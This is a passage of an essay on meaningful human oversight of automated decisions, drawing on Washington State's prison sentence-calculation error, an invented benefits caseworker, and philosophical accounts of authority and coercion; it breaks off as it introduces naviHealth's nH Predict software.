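# Authority, coercion and meaningful human oversight of automated decisions

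## Automated decisions and the people who review them

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person check, approve, change or stop what a computer system produces about someone else. Public offices and companies use such systems to decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and a staff member, the reviewer, often has the final say. Lawmakers rely on this oversight, and the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems in sensitive fields. But a reviewer can have the final say and still add nothing to the decision. Philosophers have long studied a related problem, the difference between following a directive one could refuse and yielding to force, and their work helps distinguish meaningful oversight from empty oversight.

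### Thirteen years of wrong release dates

An error in Washington State's prison software shows how long people can act on a computer's results without testing them. In July 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Corrections had been miscounting the credit some prisoners earned for good behaviour in county jail before sentencing. The department reprogrammed its software to comply but got the formula wrong. Two former federal prosecutors, Carl Blackstone and Robert Westinghouse, reconstructed the history in the *Investigative Report* (2016) of the Washington Governor's Office.

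The mistake affected prisoners who serve a base sentence plus an enhancement, an extra term for such things as using a firearm. Good behaviour can take up to a third off most base sentences but nothing off an enhancement. The prosecutors worked through the case of a prisoner with a base sentence of 1,490 days who had spent 138 days in jail and earned 69 days of credit there. The correct method subtracts both numbers from the base sentence before calculating further credit. A third of the remaining 1,283 days is about 428, and adding the 69 days from jail makes 497, which is a third of 1,490. The software subtracted only the 69 days of credit, so it took a third of 1,421 days, about 474, and arrived at a total of 543. The prisoner would go free 46 days early, a third of his 138 days in jail, because he in effect earned credit on those days twice.

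Nobody noticed the error for ten years. In December 2012, the father of a stabbing victim learned that his son's attacker was about to leave prison, worked out the release date himself and found that the planned date was some 45 days too early. He later told a state Senate committee that the calculation took him five minutes by hand, according to TVW's *Senate committee hears from witnesses in initial hearing on DOC investigation* (2016). The department's staff redid the calculation and agreed with him.

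The department did not then stop the other releases. When it found an error of this sort, it usually calculated dates by hand until programmers had repaired the software. This time a state lawyer who regularly advised the department wrote that it needed to do so only for the one man, and could wait for the repair in every other case. A programmer and a tester estimated that the repair would take about 36 hours of work. The IT group postponed it 16 times and finished it in January 2016. The lawyer had worried about the work of recalculating hundreds of sentences, but the prosecutors found that only 25 prisoners were due for release in January 2013 and 23 the month after.

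The number of people released early is less certain than the headlines suggested. La Corte (2015), in *More than 3,000 Washington prisoners mistakenly freed early*, reported for the Associated Press that officials gave a figure of as many as 3,200 when the governor announced the error in December 2015. The prosecutors counted up to 2,176 people for the years to December 2011, though the department thought a quarter of these might be ruled out on inspection, and 1,137 for the four years after that. The total is therefore between about 2,750 and 3,300. For the later group the average error was 59 days, according to the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Sentencing calculation error 2015*. Jenkins, in *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates*, reported that two deaths resulted from the releases.

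*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the authority of digital technology, treats the case as an example of people's willingness to rely on computer output. When a senator asked the head of the department why officials had never checked the calculations, he answered that he did not believe any system was in place to catch a mistake in an algorithm. The committee's chair rejected this explanation and called it "a people mistake."

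The records manager's testimony at the same hearings complicates Weggemans's reading a little. She said her staff believed that the programming matched the department's own interpretation of the law. If so, they were trusting their employer, whose reading of a court ruling reached them through a computer. A second look might not have helped, because, as the prosecutors point out, anyone who applied the department's formula by hand would have got the same wrong date. The father got the right date because he did not start from that formula.

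### Decisions, recommendations and a caseworker

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a system makes and that takes effect without anyone assessing the case. A recommendation is an output, such as a score or a proposed answer, that goes to a person who then decides. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, similarly distinguishes full from partial automation, and counts a decision as partly automated even when an officer makes the final choice after seeing a score.

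Official definitions also depend on what the software does. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a decision involves some evaluation of personal information. A shop's card reader that rejects a type of card is only applying a rule that a person has already set. Canada's guide likewise excludes systems that automate calculations. Washington's software would probably fall outside both definitions, because it only did arithmetic with a rule that people had chosen. Yet staff relied on it as completely as they could have relied on a sophisticated system, so a system's sophistication is a poor guide to how closely people will check its results.

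Organisations also lose track of whether a human is meaningfully involved in their decisions. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those who automate recruitment were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Many did not realise it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. A recommendation becomes the decision when staff only ever pass it on, even if the organisation's paperwork still calls it a recommendation.

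In an invented example, a caseworker in a benefits office reviews claims that a scoring system has flagged as possible fraud. The system scores every claim and sends those above a threshold to her queue, with the score and a short list of the factors behind it. She must confirm or reject each flag. If she confirms it, the office suspends the payment and opens an investigation. If she rejects it, the payment continues. One flagged claim is from a man whose bank account shows a large deposit. A letter in his file explains that the money is an insurance payment for a flooded flat. The office's rules do not count such a payment as income, but the system does not use the letter when it scores the claim.

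The office and the caseworker are fictional, but the arrangement is ordinary. Canada's guide covers uses such as estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent and recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit claim.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually say a caseworker is "in the loop" if each decision needs their approval, and "on the loop" if the system runs by itself while they monitor it and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces this spatial metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision results, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway, though they can still redirect the process.

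By this test the caseworker is in the loop, because no payment stops until she confirms a flag. Suppose the office changes one setting, so that payments stop a day after the flag unless she rejects it. Her screen may look much the same, but she is now on the loop. An older scale of automation puts these two designs on neighbouring steps, as though they differed only slightly in degree. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them. That seems right, because if she misses a flag through neglect or a day off sick, the suspension now goes ahead instead of waiting for her.

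The answer also depends on which process is in question. The caseworker is in the loop for flagged claims but has no role in claims that score below the threshold. She therefore cannot tell from her queue whether the system is missing fraud among those claims or treating one group of claimants more leniently than another.

People sometimes choose to stop approving each action and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, looked at how people use Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software for its user and can ask for approval at each step. According to Anthropic's summary on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users switched to approving everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, so they were still paying attention. Programmers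 who do this are mostly risking their own work, but a benefits caseworker who did the same would be risking other people's ability to pay rent.

The causal test cannot show whether the person thought about the case. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off puts someone in the loop however routine it has become. So the caseworker is still in the loop if she confirms forty flags in ten minutes without opening a file. Each suspension requires her click, but she has no influence on which claims are suspended. This is ratification, which means approving a result without an assessment that could have changed it.

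A caseworker can agree with the system and still make her own judgment, as she does if she opens the flooded man's file, reads the letter, finds that the dates do not match and confirms the flag. If she confirms the flag without reading the file, she has ratified it. The office's log will show the same entry in both cases.

### Three relations in one office

Discussions of oversight often speak of "authority" as though there were one relation to discuss, and the benefits office contains at least three.

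The reviewer is under pressure from both the system and the employer. The caseworker sees the score before she has formed her own view, and her managers decide how many flags she must clear in a day and whether she has to justify a rejection in writing. It makes sense to treat the system and the employer together because staff usually encounter the software as a tool their employer bought and told them to use, rather than as an independent adviser. The records manager in Washington described her staff's trust in roughly these terms.

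The reviewer, in turn, has power over the system. She can reject a flag, and in some offices she could also correct the data or have the system switched off. Her formal power is her recognised right in the organisation to change or stop a decision. The AI Act calls this "authority", which can be confused with the philosophical sense of the term.

The institution also has power over the affected person. The office can suspend the man's payment whether he agrees or not. He may be able to appeal, but he cannot reject the decision himself.

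Weggemans describes the scan cars that some cities use for parking enforcement. Cameras on the roof read number plates, a computer compares them with a list of paid sessions, and in many cities an officer at a desk decides what to do about each alert. A driver who is fined has to pay whether or not he thinks the fine is fair. That does not mean the officer had no choice, since nobody fines the officer for dismissing an alert. A city that points to the officer's right to dismiss alerts shows that the officer has power over the system, but not how far the alerts, the workload and the supervisor influence the way the officer uses it.

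Ratification arises mainly in the reviewer's relation to the system and the employer. Reviewers first need the formal power to change a result, because without it they have nothing to exercise judgment on. But they may have full formal power and not use it. After December 2012, Washington's officials had all they needed to halt the early releases. The lawyer's memorandum was advice that the department was, in the prosecutors' words, "by no means required to follow", and the records manager had already ordered a hand calculation for one prisoner. She and her colleagues held the lawyer in high regard, and they left the other prisoners' calculations to the software.

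### Authority, coercion and persuasion

That episode is a nearly pure case of authority in the philosophers' sense. In a relation of authority, people follow a directive they could refuse, without being forced or argued into it. Coercion gets someone to act by threatening a penalty for refusal or by forcing the act outright. Persuasion offers reasons, which the listener weighs and may reject.

A caseworker in the benefits office might confirm a flag because she has compared the listed factors with the file and finds them convincing. She might also confirm it because it comes from the system, which she assumes is more reliable than her own judgment, or because her manager counts rejections and her contract is up for renewal. An outsider who sees only the confirmed flag cannot tell which reason applied, and the remedies differ. More training in how the score works could help a caseworker who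 trusts it too much, but would do little for one who already sees the error and fears for her job.

The central question is when a reviewer's approval is a judgment and when it only ratifies an output, and how far the distinction between authority and coercion helps to answer it. The two distinctions do not match exactly. A caseworker under no threat may approve every flag out of trust in the system, and a frightened one may still open the file, find the letter about the flood and reject the flag.

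## Authority as obedience by people who could refuse

A caseworker who approves every flag because they trust the system could still reject any of them. Two mid-twentieth-century philosophers saw this kind of unused freedom as the mark of authority, which they distinguished from both force and argument.

### Kojève's definition

Alexandre Kojève made his name in Paris in the 1930s with lectures on Hegel. He signed the manuscript of a short book on authority in Marseille in 1942, two years after France's defeat, but it came out in French only in 2004. Kojève (2020) noted in *La noción de autoridad*, the Spanish edition, that earlier writers had studied how authority arises and how it passes from one holder to the next but had seldom asked what it is.

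He answered that an agent has authority when it can act on others without their reacting against it, although they are able to. The last condition matters most. Millerman School's online summary, *The Notion of Authority*, words it in English as "despite being capable of doing so".

Winczewski (2022), in *Fenomenologia autorytetu w ujęciu Alexandre Kojève’a*, a Polish study of the book, gives the example of an order to leave a room. One person tells another to go, and he goes. If the speaker has to push him out or explain why he should leave, the speaker has met resistance and lacks authority over him at that moment. Tutt (2015), in *The Amputated Father*, quotes Kojève's remark that authority is the possibility of acting without compromise, so a speaker who gets him to leave by conceding another ten minutes has not done it by authority either.

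Hypnosis shows why the ability to react matters. Suppose a hypnotist tells a man in a deep trance to leave, and he leaves. Anyone watching from the corridor sees perfect obedience, with no force, argument or protest. But the man could not have opposed the order, so his compliance reveals nothing about how he regards the hypnotist, who has simply operated him. If the hypnotist wakes him and repeats the order, the man may go or he may laugh, and only now can his going count as obedience to authority. (Real hypnosis may leave people more control than this. The example needs only a trance deep enough to remove the choice.)

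Kojève also held that authority requires recognition by the people under it. They can withdraw that recognition at any time, so he considered authority purely human and contrasted it with divine commands, which nobody can challenge.

### Father, Master, Leader and Judge

Kojève thought there were four basic reasons why people who could object do not, and he gave each a name that he did not mean literally.

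The Father has authority because he came first and is the origin of something. Kojève included here the authority of the old over the young, of an author over a work, and of the dead over the living, as when someone keeps a promise made at a deathbed. This kind of authority passes by inheritance and is the only kind that requires no talent.

The Master has authority because he risked his life when someone else would not. Kojève took this from Hegel's story of a fight to the death for prestige, in which one fighter submits to survive, and extended it to the authority of victors over the defeated and soldiers over civilians. Of his types of authority, this one fits his own definition worst. A man who submits to save his life seems to have yielded to a threat, and it is hard to say when his fear turns into recognition of the other's courage.

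The Leader sees further than the rest and has a plan that they adopt. Kojève's example was Xenophon, a Greek soldier. An army of mercenaries stranded in Persia made him their commander because he had worked out how to get them out. Managers have this kind of authority over staff, and officers over their men.

The Judge has authority because people believe him to be just. Kojève took his example from the Greek historian Herodotus, who told how the Medes lived in lawlessness until Deioces began to administer justice in his own village. Others saw the benefits and offered to make him king. An honest person can have a Judge's authority without holding any office, and nobody can inherit it or win it by a vote. Kojève also believed that it could counterbalance the other three kinds of authority and even destroy them.

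Most real authority mixes these grounds, and a head of state needs all four. Winczewski fairly objects that Kojève arrived at them by intuition and speculation, and there is no reason to think the list complete. It still helps distinguish the kinds of authority people hold in an office. The manager who sets the caseworker's targets is a Leader, if anything. The caseworker's own role comes closest to that of the Judge, a type in which Kojève included arbitrators and overseers. Her claim to the flooded man's respect depends on whether she weighed his case fairly. If she only passes on flags, the office can still stop his payment, but he has no reason to accept her decision as a judgment.

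### Arendt's argument and the loss of authority

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1961) distinguishes authority from both force and persuasion in her essay "What Is Authority?", published in *Between Past and Future*. Because authority demands obedience, people confuse it with power or violence, yet "where force is used, authority itself has failed". Authority does not work through persuasion either, since to argue with someone is to treat them as an equal who is entitled to be convinced. An authority and those who obey it stand in a hierarchy that both sides regard as right. Weggemans quotes a later remark of hers that a father can lose his authority either by beating his child, and so behaving like a tyrant, or by starting to argue with him, and so treating him as an equal.

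Arendt objected to social scientists who defined things by their function and so called anything that makes people obey "authority". She replied that using the heel of her shoe to drive a nail into the wall did not make the heel a hammer. By the same reasoning, a high rate of confirmed flags does not show that the system has authority over the caseworkers.

Arendt also claimed that authority "has vanished from the modern world", and suggested that her title should have been in the past tense. She argued that both the word and the experience were Roman. Plato had looked for something similar and taken his models from private life, such as the relation between doctor and patient, in which the patient comes under the doctor's authority by falling ill, before the doctor has ordered anything. But most people could not see the truths that were supposed to give philosophers their right to rule,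 so Plato resorted to tales of punishment after death, which Arendt considered a device for enforcing obedience without open violence.

The Roman Senate had real authority. Power belonged to the people, while the elders of the Senate had *auctoritas*, a word related to the verb for "augment". They added the weight of the city's founding, and of the ancestors who had carried it on, to decisions made by others. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen described this authority as "more than advice and less than a command". For Arendt it depended on religion and an unbroken tradition. Both had been weakening for centuries before authority, the most stable of the three, also gave way, and by her own day the loss had spread even to the raising of children.

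Tortorella's *L'autorité en crise* compares the two philosophers and finds that they agree on what authority is and both start from a sense that it is in crisis, but disagree about the extent of the damage. Kojève thought that only the Father's authority had been lost, and that the Master's, the Leader's and the Judge's remained. He blamed the eighteenth-century theorist Montesquieu, who divided the state's power among lawmakers, government and courts and left no place in it for tradition.

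Experiments on obedience make it hard to believe that authority has disappeared altogether. Weggemans recounts studies that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran with more than a thousand people. An experimenter told each participant to give increasingly strong electric shocks to an unseen person who kept answering questions wrongly. The shocks were fake and the screams came from actors. Although the experimenter could not punish anyone who stopped, Milgram concluded that adults would go to almost any length at an authority's command.

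Arendt had said that she was not discussing "authority in general", only a form of it that once held throughout the Western world, so she could have answered that a man running a laboratory does not have the kind of authority the Roman Senate had. Milgram found that people obeyed when they could refuse, without a shared tradition to explain why they should obey. Such obedience is enough for staff in a benefits office to defer to a score. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority addresses the separate question of whether they have good reason to defer.

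### Whether authority needs force behind it

States are a difficulty for this view because they claim authority over their citizens and also fine and imprison them. If force shows that authority has failed, a state's authority seems to fail every time the state enforces a law.

In Kojève's account of law, as Winczewski explains, a court's judgment has authority for people who recognise it, and the police can enforce it against those who do not. A woman who pays a fine because the court ordered it is under the court's authority, while a neighbour who pays the same fine only because a bailiff has come has been coerced. The state combines authority and force, but any particular act of obedience may result entirely from one or the other. Kojève added that without authority the rule of law would be an empty notion, presumably because no state has enough officers to enforce the law against everyone.

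The Roman case suggests that authority can work without force. The Senate could not issue legally binding commands, yet the popular assembly usually did what it urged. The emperor Augustus is a less innocent example. In his account of his reign, which Weggemans quotes, he wrote that he excelled everyone in *auctoritas* but had no more official power than his colleagues. A few lines earlier he had mentioned ending the civil wars and being in complete control of affairs. His colleagues almost certainly had this in mind when they listened to his advice.

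In Weggemans's summary, the historian of religions Bruce Lincoln held that a teacher or an army officer has authority partly because everyone knows that they may punish disobedience. But when the officer actually has to punish someone, he has lost his authority over that person, at least for the time being.

This describes well how armies and schools feel from the inside, but it counts too many cases as authority. A threat can be the only reason someone obeys even if nobody ever carries it out. Lincoln went further and counted people who only act as though they trusted and respected the speaker, as a frightened subordinate does. It seems better to ask what would happen if the penalty went away. Suppose the benefits office requires a written justification for each rejected flag, and the caseworker rejects almost none. If the office drops the requirement and she starts rejecting many more,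 the paperwork was holding her back. If she still rejects almost none, she may well be deferring to the score.

Some philosophers see coercion as one of the instruments of authority, alongside persuasion, rather than as its opposite, and they take frequent use of it as a sign of weakness. This may be the more natural way to talk about governments. In the benefits office, however, it would group the caseworker who trusts the system with the one who fears for her job, although their cases need different remedies.

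### Reasons kept in reserve

Arendt's exclusion of argument raises a more practical problem. Patients ask doctors what their pills are for, and most still take them. If giving reasons ends authority, these patients are no longer under the doctor's authority once they ask, even though they follow the prescription. The same would apply to a reviewer who asks for an explanation of a score.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich argued that authority depends on a "capacity for reasoned elaboration", meaning that there are good reasons for complying and the person in authority could and would explain them if asked. Weggemans gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take pills three times a day. The patient obeys without discussion because she assumes that there is a medical explanation and that the doctor knows it. Lincoln agreed that people in authority hold persuasion in reserve,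 as they do force, but he thought that their authority is suspended while they explain.

In practice, patients obey a doctor because they believe the doctor could explain the advice, so a charlatan in a white coat can get the same obedience. In the 1970s, the psychologist Leonard Bickman showed how much appearance matters by sending an assistant into the street to give orders to passers-by. They complied much more often when the assistant wore a police-style uniform than when he was dressed as a milkman or in ordinary clothes.

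Washington's prison records office was an odder case. An explanation was available, since someone could have shown the staff the formula on request, but the formula was wrong. Friedrich's standard asks for good reasons, so by that standard the software never deserved the deference it got for thirteen years. Lincoln's and Weggemans's accounts are about what people accept, and by that measure the deference was as real as any other.

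The objection is correct in the reviewer's case, but it does no harm. A caseworker who asks why the system flagged a claim and compares the answer with the file is not following authority while she does so. She is open to persuasion, and the answer may persuade her. The office is supposed to be paying her to make this kind of check, and she can still trust the system on the next claim.

But asking for an explanation is not enough. Her screen already shows the factors behind each score, and in the flooded man's case one of them is a large deposit. She may glance at the list, see that there are reasons and click "confirm". The list then reassures her that someone could explain, much as the white coat reassures the patient. If she instead wonders whether this deposit counts as income, she will turn to the letter in the file.

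### Free to refuse and never judging

If the office removes the "reject" button from the caseworker's screen, she can still open files and read letters, but she can only confirm a flag. On Kojève's definition, she is not following the system's authority, any more than the man in the trance was following the hypnotist's. No one can tell from her confirmations what she thinks of the score. The design of the screen determines the outcome, so her name on the decision is misleading.

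If the office restores the caseworker's override button, she can exercise judgment again. She can also defer to the system, which she could not do while she had no way to refuse. The freedom to refuse makes real review possible, but authority also presupposes it, so the right to override does not prove oversight. A caseworker who could reject every flag but ratifies them all unread because they come from the system is a clear case of obedience to authority.

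Bad habits are not the only source of the conflict between authority and review. People who follow an authority accept what it tells them because of its source, and they set aside their own view of the content. Weggemans reports that one theorist calls this a "surrender of judgement". But a review adds only the reviewer's own view of the content, so the more completely she follows the system, the closer the result comes to the system's output with a signature underneath. Arendt noticed a similar split in Plato's picture of the master, who knows what should be done, and the slave, who does it. A caseworker who clicks through her queue also acts without knowing what should be done, though unlike the slave she is free to stop at any time.

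The reviewer can confirm a flag without thinking and without obeying any authority. Late on a Friday, she may confirm the last thirty flags because she wants to go home, with no opinion of the system. Kojève's bare definition of authority would seem to cover her, since she could react and does not, but his requirement of recognition excludes her because she isn't deferring to anything. The flooded man loses his payment whether or not she defers to the system.

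Deference can be reasonable. If the caseworker has compared her past decisions with the system's and found that the system does better on some type of claim, she has a reason to follow it on those claims, and Raz's theory is largely about when such reasons hold. She has then judged the system, even if she has not judged the individual claim. A caseworker who has checked neither the system nor the claim can say only that she was free to refuse.

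### Control over a machine

On the accounts of Kojève and Arendt, a person who stops the scoring system by pressing a button exercises control over it, not authority. The system halts because the button interrupts the process. It does not recognise her as having a right to stop it, and it cannot choose to defy her, because it has no wants. People who write about oversight often say that humans should keep "authority over AI", but they usually have in mind this kind of control.

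The legal philosopher Himma (2024) builds this limit into his theory in *The Nature of Authority*, which holds that authoritative directives come from personal, rationally competent beings and govern the behaviour of such beings. A program that scores benefit claims is not such a being. Chatbots are a less clear case because they refuse some requests, and someone might take this as the ability to react that Kojève had in mind. By Himma's test, these refusals would count only if the chatbot were a person. An office that wants a reliable stop button doesn't need to settle this question, because the button should work however the program would respond to a request to stop.

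Control and authority also fail in different ways. Authority lapses when people stop recognising it, while control fails because of a loose connection, a permission that nobody set up, or a delay. If the caseworker stops the system an hour after it has sent the day's suspensions to the payments department, she has no control over those suspensions. Testing the stop button before it is needed can reveal such failures.

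A stop button lets a caseworker halt a scoring system, but it gives her no authority over the system or the people around it. If she halts it because she has noticed that it ignores letters about insurance payments, her manager may switch it back on five minutes later. To keep it off, she needs either formal power that he has to respect or enough standing that he leaves it off on her word. She has authority over him if he could refuse but does as she says without a threat or an argument.

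## Coercion as refusal blocked or made costly

Suppose a caseworker has stopped an automated scoring system and her manager wants it running again. He can get his way without her accepting his authority, either by warning her that her contract depends on it or by removing her access to the stop button. Only the warning leaves her a choice about whether to give in. Philosophers disagree about whether both count as coercion. The disagreement matters for oversight because an office that wants real judgments from its reviewers has to remedy threats and lost access in different ways.

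### Nozick's six conditions

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay called "Coercion". Earlier writers, from Thomas Aquinas to Kant, had linked coercion mainly to the force and punishment that rulers use against lawbreakers. Nozick asked instead how a threat enters into the choice of the person who receives it. Suppose the manager tells the caseworker that the office will not renew the contract of anyone who rejects more than one flag in twenty, and she is about to go over the limit. On a simplified version of Nozick's account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the manager coerces her if and only if:

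1. he aims to keep her from rejecting the flag;
2. he communicates a claim to her;
3. the claim indicates that if she rejects the flag, he will bring about something that makes rejecting it less desirable to her than not rejecting it;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not reject the flag;
6. part of her reason for not rejecting it is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Under the fourth condition, a bluff can count as coercion if she believes it. The sixth distinguishes her from a colleague who hears the same warning but confirms the same flag because he trusts the score. The manager has not coerced him, because the warning makes no difference to his decision.

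The fifth condition is more doubtful. It implies that if she rejects the flag and loses her contract, she was not coerced. Most philosophers who write on the subject accept this, but whether she gives in may depend on her mood that afternoon, and it seems odd for a judgment about the manager to depend on that. Some philosophers therefore distinguish coercion, which has to succeed, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt. Anyone inspecting the office would do better to look for coerciveness, since a rule that punishes rejections is a problem even when someone defies it.

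Nozick's account of coercion also leaves out direct force. If the manager grabs her hand and presses it onto the mouse, she has not acted, so the account has no coerced choice to explain.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

A threat and an offer have the same logical form. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her purse and leave her alone if she hands it over. A salesman tells a customer that she will get a holiday if she pays and won't if she doesn't. Philosophers tell threats from offers by comparing the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, meaning how things would normally have stood. The passer-by would normally keep her purse and walk home unhurt, so the robber is threatening to make her worse off. The customer would normally get no holiday without paying, so the salesman is only making an offer.

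The comparison becomes harder when people disagree about what is normal. If the manager promises a bonus to staff who reject few flags, those who reject more still get their ordinary pay, so he seems to be making an offer. But suppose the office has paid everyone the same bonus for ten years and staff count on it for their rent. If he announces that only those who reject few flags will now get it, that sounds much more like a threat.

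Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can refer to what people predict or to what they are entitled to. He illustrated the difference with a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the beating the slave would have predicted, but a threat if the baseline is how he ought to be treated, which is not to be beaten. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick proposed using the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

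The philosopher Alan Wertheimer relied on the moral baseline more openly. In his book *Coercion* (1987), a proposal is coercive if it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. An employer who threatens to dismiss people for not working does not meet the first condition, because they have no claim to be paid for nothing. Whether the limit of one rejection in twenty is coercive therefore depends on what the caseworker's job is. If she rejects flags without opening the files, a manager who warns her is only holding her to her duties. If she rejects them because the files support the claimants, he is threatening to punish her for doing the work he hired her to do. A flat limit applies to both kinds of rejection, including those by the caseworker who has read the letter about the flooded flat.

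Whether a threat meets the second part of Wertheimer's test depends partly on what it is meant to make someone do. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could reasonably be expected to refuse to commit murder. By the same reasoning, the caseworker's fear of losing her contract is a better excuse for a suspension that delays a payment by two days than for one she knows will make a family lose its home.

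### Coercion as enforcement

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, the philosopher Scott Anderson (2010) argues that Nozick and his successors are wrong to focus on the person threatened rather than the coercer. He calls theirs the "pressure" approach because it looks for a threat's effect on that person's will. He defends an older "enforcement" approach, which looks at the coercer's power to determine what another person will or will not do. His model cases are police officers making arrests, robbers, and states enforcing their laws. He treats handcuffing or imprisoning someone as a central example of coercion, while on Nozick's account it is not coercion.

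Anderson also argues that enforcement explains why threats work. The coercer either creates a difference in power or exploits an existing one, and he can use it to disable the other person directly or to back up a demand. Theories that consider only the victim's perceived costs and benefits do almost nothing to explain how a robber came to be in a position to make his threat.

Anderson's approach handles long-standing arrangements better than Nozick's. After five years under the limit on rejections, the caseworker may no longer think of rejecting a doubtful flag. If she no longer weighs the threat when deciding on any particular flag, it is hard to say whether Nozick's sixth condition holds. Nozick raised similar questions and left them unanswered. Anderson can point to the standing rule and the power behind it, much as one can call the criminal law coercive without identifying a burglar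 it deterred.

Anderson's approach is less convincing about employers because his examples of power are force and violence, and declining to renew a contract involves neither. The philosopher Joan McGregor offers a better test for workplaces. Under her test, the weaker party depends on the stronger for lack of alternatives, and the stronger party controls whether the weaker suffers some serious harm and takes advantage of that control. A caseworker with a mortgage in a town with one large employer meets this test, while one with three job offers probably does not.

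### Closing an option and putting a price on it

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg pictured a person's options as a network of switches that somebody else may take control of. Compulsion closes an option altogether, as handcuffs do. Coercive pressure leaves the option open but attaches a penalty to it. The robber's victim can keep her purse or avoid being hurt, but in Feinberg's terms the robber has closed the combination of the two. The manager has done the same to the caseworker, who can reject the flag or keep her contract, but not both.

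Pressure comes in degrees, because refusing has worse consequences for some people than for others. Feinberg measured it by how unwelcome the threatened outcome is to the person concerned, and described ways of calculating the "total coercive burden" on her. Strangely, this means that the threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone terrified of it, and that an extremely tempting offer might also count as coercive. But the approach suits offices, where the same warning matters less to someone about to retire than to someone on probation. An employer who wants to know whether staff can reject automated flags should ask how the rule affects the person with the most to lose.

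### Speed bumps and gates

Physical design can also block an option or penalize it. A speed limit sign depends on drivers to obey it and police to fine those who don't. A speed bump penalizes speeding directly, with a jolt and perhaps a broken spring, but a driver in enough of a hurry can still choose to take it fast. A gate that opens only for residents' key cards stops drivers without one, whatever they decide.

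The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term technological management for control like the gate's, where the design removes the option to disobey. One of his examples is a golf cart with satellite positioning that cannot leave its designated path. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025, *Cambridge Law Journal*) also applies the term to designs that make disobedience unfeasibly difficult, so a severe enough speed bump would qualify.

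Brownsword and another legal scholar, Mireille Hildebrandt, argue that law, unlike such control, states what people ought to do and leaves them able to do otherwise. Because modern law is written, people can also dispute a rule's meaning in court. Suppose a father is driving a feverish child to hospital and the shortest way is past a "no entry" sign. He can ignore the sign, receive a fine and explain himself to a judge, who may excuse him or decide that the rule was never meant for emergencies. If he meets a locked gate instead, he has to turn round. He has committed no offence, so no judge will consider whether the gate should have opened. For Brownsword, the gate shows him only what is possible, not what he ought to do. Hildebrandt regards this as a distinct "technological" kind of norm and wants engineers to build ways of contesting decisions into the systems.

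The same contrast applies in the benefits office. If a written rule tells the caseworker to confirm every flag above a certain score, she can still break it for the man with the flooded flat and defend her decision to her manager, and the office may learn that the rule is a bad one. If her screen has no "reject" button, she can't make the exception, so she has no decision to defend and the office can't learn from it.

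Ződi and Bódig reply that the rules now apply to other people, namely the gate's designer, its owner and any public body that licensed it. The law can tell all of them what they may block and hold them responsible when they get it wrong. Ződi and Bódig write that regulation is "always normative for some stakeholders and non-normative for others". They also think the contrast with law relies too heavily on the courtroom. Safety standards for buildings and vehicles already dictate conduct in detail beforehand and leave little to argue about afterwards.

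This is a good answer to the fear that design will replace law, and it gives the father someone to complain to afterwards. But it does not help him at the gate, and Ződi and Bódig concede that such a design does switch off the guidance for people in his position. The man whose payment stopped could similarly complain about whoever ordered a screen without a "reject" button, but the only name on the decision is the caseworker's.

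### Four ways to arrange an override

With these distinctions, the caseworker's situation can be described under four different arrangements.

A caseworker's screen may offer no way to override an automated flag on a claim. Whether that compels her depends on what happens if she does nothing. If payments stop a day after the flag whatever she does, she is compelled, because she cannot change the result. If each suspension requires her click, she can leave the flag alone, and the claimant keeps his payments while his claim stays in her queue. An office that wants to prevent this will probably set a deadline and punish people who miss it, and then it is coercing her as well.

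The office may allow overrides but penalise them, as the manager does with his limit. Her compliance is then coerced, provided that the penalty is for overriding as such and is too serious for her to reasonably ignore. Losing a contract is serious enough for most people, but a sour look from the manager is not. She still makes a choice, since Aquinas thought that someone who acts from fear of a threat acts voluntarily, unlike someone dragged along by force. She therefore bears some responsibility for the flags she confirms against her own judgment, though much of it lies with the manager.

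Alternatively, overriding may carry no penalty but take a long time. If confirming a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires a twenty-minute form, a reviewer can reject at most 22 flags in a working day of seven and a half hours, even if she does nothing else. Nobody has threatened her, but every rejection uses up time she needs for reading other files. This puts her under pressure, but it isn't coercion as long as nobody punishes her for the backlog. Written reasons are useful because a colleague can check them later. The office could keep them and remove the pressure by requiring as much writing to confirm a flag as to reject one. If it keeps lengthening the rejection form instead, the pressure will at some point amount to compulsion, because nobody could finish the form in time to affect the decision.

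Finally, rejecting an automated decision may take the reviewer no more time than confirming it, and harm her prospects no more. Her compliance is then free, as Kojève thought authority required, though she may still approve everything out of habit or misplaced trust.

A reviewer who can reject a flag has the same formal power whether rejecting it takes one click, takes twenty minutes or ends her career.

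### The 1% target at naviHealth

Former employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, have described working under a penalty of this kind. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home, for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to public health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million people, and predicts when the patient will be able to leave the facility.

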